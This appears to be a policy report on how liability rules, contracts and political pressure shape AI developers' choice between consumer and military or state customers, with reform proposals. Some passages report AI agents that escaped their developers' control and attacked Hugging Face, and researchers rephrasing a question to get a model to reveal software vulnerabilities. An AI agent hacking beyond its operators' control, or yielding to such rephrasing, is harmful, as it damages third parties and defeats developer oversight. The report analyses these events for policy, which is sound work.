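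A developer that can't tolerate consumer lawsuits could ask legislators for relief instead of seeking different customers. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, law professor Jonathan Zittrain predicts that developers will do this, saying they can't afford to run their models if they are held responsible for everything the models produce. Social media companies made the same argument for years, and it worked well enough that few of them had to move into another business.

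### What puts AI companies off defence work

In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) asked companies directly why they accept or avoid military work. Bowne, an American military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of many sizes and then interviewed some of them. Most research on military buying starts from the Pentagon's needs, but Bowne wanted to know how suppliers saw the Pentagon.

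The companies found the government an attractive customer despite its contract law and purchasing procedures, which Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles. They preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work went on, and disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no equivalent in the commercial market.

Those preferences are hard to reconcile with the claim that the legal gap steers AI companies toward state uses. The arrangements Bowne recommends for attracting these companies give suppliers more freedom to experiment, which weakens their defence under Boyle because that defence depends on precise specifications. If legal protection were a large part of what drew AI companies to the military, some of them should have wanted more detailed specifications, but Bowne found that they generally preferred less detailed ones.

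Bowne's survey covered barriers to entry, cost, intellectual property, ethics, and the risk that military work would damage a company's image or its other business. The interview findings fall under similar headings, none of which concerns lawsuits by injured people. The companies may still have considered such lawsuits, since people often talk about what a researcher asks about. Bowne did this research between 2019 and 2023, before families began suing chatbot companies, and an executive comparing the two markets today might well mention lawsuits.

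Government work is legally riskier than commercial work in some ways. The most expensive risk may be liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government overpaid by $10 million because a developer knowingly exaggerated its model's accuracy, the developer would owe at least $30 million. An employee who reported the lie could keep a share of the money, an incentive that staff at consumer companies usually lack. The Boyle defence would not protect the developer, because the plaintiff is the government itself.

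Koesters and Lemons think AI companies are more exposed than makers of ordinary weapons. A manufacturer can list the many parts of a fighter aircraft, but an AI system may depend on scraped training data, another company's model, thousands of pieces of open-source software and rented computers. A contractor that certifies its cybersecurity and supply chain is in effect vouching for all of them. Still, this kind of liability was far smaller than tort liability in 3M's earplug dispute, the one case that allows a comparison.

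Federal agencies can also end almost any contract whenever they like. The company gets its costs and a reasonable profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest, and Koesters and Lemons say settlements are taking longer. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a contract would earn $20 million in profit, spread evenly over its life, and a liability shield saves the supplier $2 million in expected damages. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agency cancels halfway through, the supplier loses $2 million on average, which offsets the shield's entire benefit.

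The supplier is not as free to leave. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that standard defence contracts require a company to keep working while it disputes the terms, which commercial contracts seldom do. Officials also report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other agencies consult these reports before awarding new work. A developer that stops work mid-contract because it dislikes how the military is using its model may therefore breach the contract and reduce its chances of winning another.

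### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By 2026 the Pentagon had approved Anthropic's Claude for use on its classified systems. American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department was demanding the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose, "free from usage policy constraints". Anthropic would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

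In late February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred its models from defence contracts. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work at about the same time.

Anthropic sued, and according to Trope, a federal district court found the Pentagon's measures unlawful in late March and temporarily suspended them. The ruling did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, which said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models and would no longer rely on one supplier. The same week, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline for a time. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*,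 writes that this order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August the district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

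The legal gap doesn't seem to explain these decisions. In February, two months before the Supreme Court decided Hencely, Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, one of which was autonomous weapons. Saleh's broad battlefield protection still stood, so companies were about as well shielded as they have ever been from liability for a model that failed in combat. OpenAI signed an agreement when the same law applied.

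Fear of lawsuits could explain why Amodei warned that the models were too unreliable for such weapons, but it can't explain Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. It also can't explain why the company risked a contract, its standing with every other agency and some of its commercial sales, when most lawyers would have called the liability remote.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, if a developer keeps control of its model's safeguards, the government may treat that control as a threat. If the developer gives up control and builds what officials specify, it pleases its customer and strengthens its defence under Boyle. In this narrow sense, liability law and political pressure both favour models that the military designs for itself.

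### Budgets, wars, convictions and pressure

Toh and Ayoub document that the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies have grown rapidly since 2017, and especially since 2020. The rules that protect contractors barely changed in those years, so they can't explain the timing on their own. A change in 2026 made the rules less protective.

Military spending and war changed much more than the legal gap did. The US defence budget reached $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026, more than 13% above the year before, and the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion of it for autonomous systems. Toh and Ayoub trace part of this spending to the war in Ukraine, the first fought with drones on a large scale. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also gave officials a new kind of product to buy. These causes are connected, since wars raise budgets and useful new technology attracts some of the money.

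OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, nine months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, and won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, two months before the Raine family sued. These dates weaken the argument that families' lawsuits against chatbot companies steered OpenAI toward state uses by widening the legal gap from the consumer side. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected the lawsuits, though nobody has produced evidence that they did. The dates also can't rule out that the legal gap made each extra dollar of defence spending slightly more attractive without starting the move toward state uses.

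Personal convictions have pushed companies both toward and away from state work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, which then used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. In their letter, which Trope quotes, they objected to "the business of war" and warned of damage to the brand and to recruitment, but did not mention the risk of being sued. Google finished the contract and did not seek another for Maven, but it continued to sell the armed forces and the CIA other services, such as cloud computing and software that spots corrosion on ships.

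Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, took the opposite view, saying at a 2019 event that helping the American government against China was always the ethical choice. Like many people who run defence companies, he profits from such work, so his principles are hard to separate from his interests. The head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office said at the same event that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project, so Google's staff were not typical of the industry.

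Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the responsible development of AI against shareholders' profits. This legal form gives the company more room than most to act on its convictions, so its behavior is poor evidence of how an ordinary company would respond to the same legal incentives.

Government pressure is the newest of these forces and perhaps the strongest. After the supply-chain designation, every other developer could see what business it might lose by refusing the Pentagon. A liability shield might save a developer part of the cost of a $200 million contract, while a designation threatens sales to any business that also works for the Pentagon. But pressure can also drive companies away. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, warned that sudden orders like the one in June could make developers hesitate to release new models. A company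 that has watched the government turn on a supplier may decide it is safer to avoid government contracts.

The designation has not ruined Anthropic so far. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for the company, but Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth mainly to weaker models and stronger competition.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

All these explanations predict that AI companies will do more work for the state when defence budgets rise, so researchers need cases where the predictions differ to tell them apart.

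| Main cause | What companies would do |
|---|---|
| The legal gap | Prefer contracts with an indemnity or approved specifications to equally large ones without |
| Budgets | Follow the largest contracts, whatever the legal protection |
| Wars | Move toward defence at the same time in countries with different liability rules |
| Convictions | Refuse or accept particular uses regardless of protection |
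| Government pressure | Change their terms soon after officials threaten them or a rival |

Britain would make a useful comparison. British soldiers can sue over equipment decisions that American soldiers can't challenge, yet both countries responded to the same war in Ukraine. If British AI start-ups turned to defence as quickly as American ones, the war explains the move better than the law does. The comparison is imperfect because the British government would often be the defendant, not the supplier, and because many start-ups hope to sell in both countries.

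Illinois offers a cleaner test because in August 2024 it amended its biometric privacy law so that a person can recover damages once, instead of once for every scan. The amendment reduced the damages companies could expect to pay private plaintiffs and was unrelated to police budgets or foreign wars. If liability had been pushing facial recognition companies toward police customers, their private sales in Illinois should have recovered relative to those in Texas, where a similar law lets only the attorney general sue. The comparison would have to exclude Clearview, since its settlement bans private sales regardless of damages.

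Researchers could also compare one company's public customers with each other. A developer selling the same model to the Army and to a city police department has a better chance of using the Boyle defense for the Army sale. If that difference matters, researchers should find the developer charging the city more, insisting on stronger indemnities from it, or refusing city business more often. Many cities publish their contracts, so researchers could do this now.

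The best evidence would be the companies' internal memos on whether to bid for contracts, the insurance quotes they receive for each kind of customer, and their requests for indemnity. Vaccine makers left records like these during the swine flu scare of 1976. Stronger evidence than any comparison of revenues would be a memo in which an AI developer turned down a military contract because the Pentagon refused to indemnify it, or dropped a consumer product and moved its engineers to a military one shielded from liability.

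## What reforms are proposed, and how would each change the gap?

Legislators could narrow the legal gap by reducing AI companies' liability to consumers or by making it easier to sue over state uses. Most of the liability bills under discussion would widen it, because they would raise companies' liability for civilian harm and leave state uses alone. State work would then become relatively more attractive to companies.

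The table uses the earlier example of an invented company. Its consumer product brings in $20 million a year and its state contract brings in $16 million, and each causes $8 million of expected harm. The rows differ only in the share of that harm the company pays for. Margins are in millions of dollars.

| Reform | Consumer share paid | State share paid | Consumer margin | State margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
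| None | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lower consumer liability | 25% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Higher consumer liability | 75% | 5% | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Higher liability for state uses | 50% | 30% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Higher liability for both | 75% | 30% | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Raising consumer liability alone increases the lead of the state use from $0.6 million to $2.6 million. A law that added 25 points to the consumer share would keep the lead at $0.6 million only if it also added 25 points to the state share. In the last row, the company would drop both products unless it raised their prices or made them safer.

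The federal bills below were still proposals in early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that AI bills will also have to survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will produce light rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks would rather hold developers responsible under existing law than write new safety rules. A liability bill may therefore have a better chance of becoming law than a licensing bill.

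### Lowering what companies owe consumers

The most ambitious attempt to limit state law is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

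The main objection is that Congress would suspend the states' protections before testing its own. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters can reply that developers would face one set of rules instead of fifty, and that the audits would be stricter than anything most states require.

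The draft's effect on the gap depends on whether the freeze would apply to ordinary tort law. If it displaced only statutes written for AI, families could still sue the company behind a chatbot for negligence. The company would save on compliance, which is part of its costs in the margin formula, but the share of harm it pays for would hardly change.

Safe harbours lower the share directly, and Dean Ball's proposal would lower it for developers that private bodies certify. These certifiers would compete for developers' fees, so they might be lenient to win business. To address this, Ball proposes that government oversee the certifiers. That could work if officials can tell a lax certifier from a strict one before something goes wrong, which is difficult when the worst harms are rare.

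Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model's design and known limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The professional would stay liable for malpractice. Critics can fairly say that this puts liability on the person less able to reduce the danger, since a doctor can't inspect a model's training. Lummis answers that the published documents would let professionals decide when to trust a model. The bill would make medical and legal AI cheaper to supply, but it would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit by the family of a teenager who used ChatGPT at home.

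Journalists reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. It would then owe more for one death than for a hundred. A possible argument for the shield supports compulsory insurance at least as well: no developer can pay for a catastrophe anyway, so the threat of liability adds little deterrence at that scale.

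The Illinois bill would probably leave the gap about the same. If $2 million of the $8 million of expected harm in each use came from rare disasters, the shield would save the company $1 million on the consumer product and $100,000 on the state contract. That would put the consumer product ahead in the example, but the real saving would be smaller because bankruptcy already caps what a company pays for disasters.

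### Raising what companies owe for civilian harm

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product, or a product that is unreasonably dangerous. The bill would settle the argument in Garcia over whether a chatbot is a product. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

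Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors reply that it only holds companies responsible for their choices. Studies of other industries found that large companies' research tended to rise with liability at moderate levels, which supports the sponsors' position on large AI developers. The studies also support Reason's objection in the case of small developers that a single verdict could bankrupt.

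The AI LEAD Act might also reach government uses, depending on how courts read it. The Boyle defence displaces state law, but a claim under the Act would arise under federal law, so a military supplier could not use the defence in its usual form. It would have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to keep the defence. If Congress wants the bill to narrow the gap rather than widen it, adding one sentence to apply the Act explicitly to products sold to the government would help a great deal.

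In a second bipartisan effort, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to address hacking by AI agents. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by agents that had escaped their developers' control, including one by roughly 1,000 OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only that they plan to.

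According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make an agent's operators civilly and criminally liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

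Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law fits badly because prosecutors in hacking cases often have to prove intent, and nobody may have intended what an agent did. He suggested letting victims sue developers, and making developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyberattack by an agent kills or seriously injures someone. Other Republicans worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Joni Ernst mentioned military and police technology in particular. That worry is a weak argument against this bill because the bill would not affect the most obvious state uses.

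The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. Unless the senators change that exemption, a developer whose agent broke into a foreign network for an intelligence agency would probably face none of the new liability. If the same agent broke into a hospital for a private customer, the developer could face prosecution. The bill would therefore create a new legal advantage for state uses of agents that are good at hacking. Legislators may think that advantage is right, since spying is part of an intelligence agency's job.

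Trahan, who had co-written the draft to freeze state laws, released a liability proposal in October 2026. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help people like the family of Suzanne Adams, who never used the product that allegedly contributed to her death.

Florida's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, wants a state law that penalizes companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. With fines added to compensation, a company could pay more than the full cost of the harm. The objection is that a chatbot may "take part" by answering a question any search engine would answer. A monitor partly addresses this objection because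 it can fix a safeguard without proof that the safeguard would have stopped a particular crime.

Another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit a minor to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). The bill would reduce a company's revenue from consumers and make it pay for more of the harm. Character.AI has already stopped offering open-ended chats to minors, so the bill would cost it less than it would cost competitors that still serve them.

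These bills can be worthwhile even though they widen the gap. Suppose a precaution costs the company $1.2 million and prevents $2 million of harm to consumers. If the company pays for 50% of the harm, the precaution saves it only $1 million, so it skips the precaution. At 75%, the precaution saves it $1.5 million, so it takes the precaution, which raises the consumer margin from −$1.0 million to −$0.7 million. People are safer, but the product is still less attractive to the company than the state contract. The European Union's new product liability rules present the same trade-off.

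### Raising liability for state uses

After Hencely, Congress can decide how much protection battlefield contractors get. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) sets out the options without recommending one. Congress could leave the matter to the courts. It could restore the broad protection of Saleh, or protect contractors only in listed situations, as it did for atomic weapons tests. It could also narrow protection further than the Supreme Court did, so that contractors are protected only when they followed a specific command and are liable whenever they used their own discretion.

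If the rule protected suppliers only when they followed specific commands, an AI developer that chose its own training images would have no protection for an error those images caused, even if the army controlled everything else about the system. Suppliers would respond by asking officials to order every choice in writing. That would at least leave a record of who decided what, which victims of AI errors usually lack.

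Congress could also limit Boyle by requiring the supplier to show that an official knew about the danger and accepted it. If the army set a targeting model to flag anything scoring above 60%, the supplier would still be protected from claims about that threshold. But it would lose the defense if the model misclassified a truck as a missile launcher with 97% confidence and no official had known about and accepted that danger. Suppliers could try to get around the rule by giving officials too many warnings to read, so the statute would have to define what counts as informing them.

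Narrowing the exceptions to the Federal Tort Claims Act would help victims, but it could make government work more attractive to suppliers. Victims who can sue the government have less need to sue the supplier, and the government can always pay. The supplier's 5% in the table might fall to 3%. Congress could prevent this by letting the government recover its costs from a careless supplier, as Congress did for swine flu vaccine in 1976.

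Congress has narrowed the exceptions before. In 2022 it let people who had drunk contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, sue the United States, and it barred the government from relying on the discretionary function exception. In 2019 it let service members claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice by military doctors, although they still cannot go to court. A similar law for AI could let people in the United States sue when an agency skipped a required test. Camp Lejeune is also the best argument against a broad law, because more than 400,000 people filed claims and the payouts can be enormous. But under a law that covered only skipped tests, an agency that ran every required test would owe nothing.

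Foreign victims need Congress to act more than other victims do, because the Supreme Court's ruling in Cisco stops judges from creating claims for them. The simplest reform would be to extend the Torture Victim Protection Act to companies and to people who knowingly help a torturer. Scheffer (2026) warns in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling lets American companies help repressive governments without civil liability. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. He also quotes the law professor Harold Koh, who fears that companies will think they are equally safe when they help the United States government commit abuses.

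Legislation would address Justice Barrett's objection to judges creating such claims, but not the complaint that the suits interfere with foreign policy. It would probably have little direct effect on companies' margins. Scheffer counts about 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. A few large settlements could still matter to a company that sells mainly surveillance software.

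Illinois could repeal the part of its biometric privacy law that exempts contractors working for state agencies and local governments. This is one of the simplest reforms and the one most likely to change which customers a company chooses. Legislators kept the exemption when they amended the law in 2024. Without the exemption, Clearview AI, which gave up its private customers and kept the police, would need consent for the faceprints it collects to serve Illinois police, just as it would to serve a shop. In Hencely, the Supreme Court wrote that states can generally regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies, so Illinois might be able to cover some federal work too.

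Police would object that no suspect consents to being identified. Legislators could address this by allowing officers to search a database of arrest photographs while refusing to exempt companies that copy everybody's pictures from the internet. Searching only arrest photographs would be less powerful, so some crimes would go unsolved.

The most radical proposal is in Crootof's 2022 law review article *War Torts*, which argues that countries should pay for the harm they do to civilians in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. A family would not have to prove a war crime or even carelessness. This would close the gap Crootof identified in the Minab case, where the United States would owe nothing for an honest mistake that broke no rule.

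Compensation for 156 deaths would cost about $39 million at the average the United States paid for each Iranian killed on flight 655, or $936,000 at the rate it paid in Kunduz. Both sums are small beside the nearly $1.3 billion the Pentagon plans to spend on Maven. Getting any government to agree would be difficult, since the countries that bomb the most would pay the most. Some people also fear that commanders would treat civilian deaths as an expense. Suppliers would owe nothing, so the state margin in the table would not change unless armies passed the cost on to suppliers or began to demand safer products.

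### The case for keeping immunity

A serious argument for immunity is that lawsuits would mainly penalize one of the two mistakes targeting software can make. If the army raises its targeting threshold from 60% to 90%, it will kill fewer truck drivers but miss more missile launchers. A driver's family can point to a death the software caused, but the families of soldiers killed by a missed launcher would struggle to blame the supplier, because the enemy fired the missile. A supplier that pays damages only for the first kind of mistake has a reason to build a system that holds its fire too often.

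Secrecy strengthens the argument. If the government withholds sensitive evidence, the court may have to dismiss the suit, as in the Patriot missile case, but if the government releases it, the enemy may learn how the system fails. Either way, the public pays for years of litigation and the family may get nothing. Litigation can also take service members away from their duties, as Justice Alito warned in Hencely.

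Suppliers might also leave. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Argues That Federal Law Precludes Tort Suits*, which summarises a brief supporting Fluor, contends that lawsuits make it harder for the military to recruit contractors for very dangerous places. The brief's lawyers used to defend such contractors, so they know the business and have an interest in the answer. The risk of losing suppliers may be greater in AI than in catering. A developer that earns under 1% of its revenue from the government can stop selling to it as easily as DuPont stopped selling material for implants, which would leave the army with weaker models.

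If suppliers stay, they may charge more. In the table, raising the state share from 5% to 30% costs the supplier $2 million. If the supplier raises its price from $16 million to $18 million, its margin returns to $1.6 million and the steering effect disappears. Taxpayers then pay the damages and both sides' legal fees. Injured soldiers can already get benefits without proving fault, so a defender of immunity can reasonably ask why the government should spend more to compensate them through the courts.

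These arguments are strongest for decisions that officials actually made in war. They are much weaker for a mistake that nobody in the government saw, and they hardly apply to a welfare agency's fraud detector or a police department's cameras. As for prices, the harm costs just as much without liability, but the injured person pays for it. 3M stayed in the military market despite the earplug litigation, but this is only mildly reassuring about whether suppliers would leave, because 3M depended more on its military business than Anthropic does.

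### Testing, reporting and other substitutes

Even if Congress continues to bar lawsuits over military AI, it can make the technology safer in other ways. In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills before the Senate took up the annual defence policy act. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the bills and says it was increasingly likely that the act would include some limits on military AI.

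| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A clear chain of command; tests with realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on some uses; error rates no higher than those of trained people |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Oversight of deployment; human review of uncertain results |
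| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design and testing that keep people in control |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study of how AI affects the people who use it |

Slotkin's bill has the clearest test. In early trials, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% in snow. A weapon that relied on that version would have failed Slotkin's test. Most of the other bills require tests without specifying what counts as passing. They also rely heavily on human judgment. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds, and Just Security doubts that people can examine targets properly at that pace.

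Just Security sorts the bills' safeguards into five groups, none of which is a right to sue. The bills could still change who wins in court. An agency that skipped a test required by statute would lose the protection of the discretionary function exception. That would help someone injured on a training range in Texas, though not a family in Minab. The same bills could also make suppliers harder to sue, because a completed test would show that officials had examined the system and approved it.

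The reporting requirement may be the most useful part for foreign families. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. A duty to keep and disclose records of such warnings would not compensate anyone, but it would give investigators, journalists and Congress evidence that would otherwise have to come from a lawsuit. Military officials will object that the records reveal how they choose targets. Giving Congress the full records and the public a summary would address most of that objection.

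The government can also use its power as a customer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a bill under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would write security standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies bidding for new federal contracts would face pressure to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meeting the standards would raise the cost of government work and might reduce the harm it does.

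A warranty goes further, because the supplier pays if the product fails. An agency could require a developer to promise that its model mislabels no more than 2% of vehicles in agreed conditions, and to refund part of the price if it does worse. The promise is owed to the agency, so an injured person would get nothing unless the contract gave them rights. The warranty would still restore some of the deterrence that a shield removes. The agency would have to measure the model's errors in use, which armies often find hard, and be willing to claim against a supplier it depends on.

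Indemnity can serve the same purpose if the government attaches conditions. A supplier that pays 5% of the harm whatever it does will not buy the precaution that costs $1 million and halves expected harm from $8 million to $4 million. But if the supplier keeps that protection only by taking the precaution, and otherwise pays 50%, complying costs it $1.2 million in all and refusing costs it $4 million, so it will comply. Victims can still collect because an indemnity leaves their claims intact. Congress could attach such conditions to Public Law 85-804, which now withdraws its protection only for wilful misconduct by senior managers. The weakness is that officials must know which precautions are worth requiring, whereas a supplier that paid for more of the harm itself would have a reason to find out.

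In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, and that this matters most in government. Immunity has always relied partly on human officials, who can refuse unlawful orders out of conscience or fear of prison. AI agents have neither motive, so if they replace those officials and obey every order, a government that nobody can sue also loses the employees who might have refused.

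Building models to refuse unlawful orders would reduce the expected harm from state uses of AI, but it wouldn't change who pays for that harm, so those uses would be no less profitable. Officials may not want such models, because refusing orders gives the developer more influence over how a model is used. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal appeals court accepted that a developer's influence over its own model could be a security risk. Congress could reduce this conflict by deciding which laws a military model must follow, instead of leaving the choice to the developer. Refusal also wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. If a target file lists a school as a barracks, a model that checks whether the attack is lawful will approve it.
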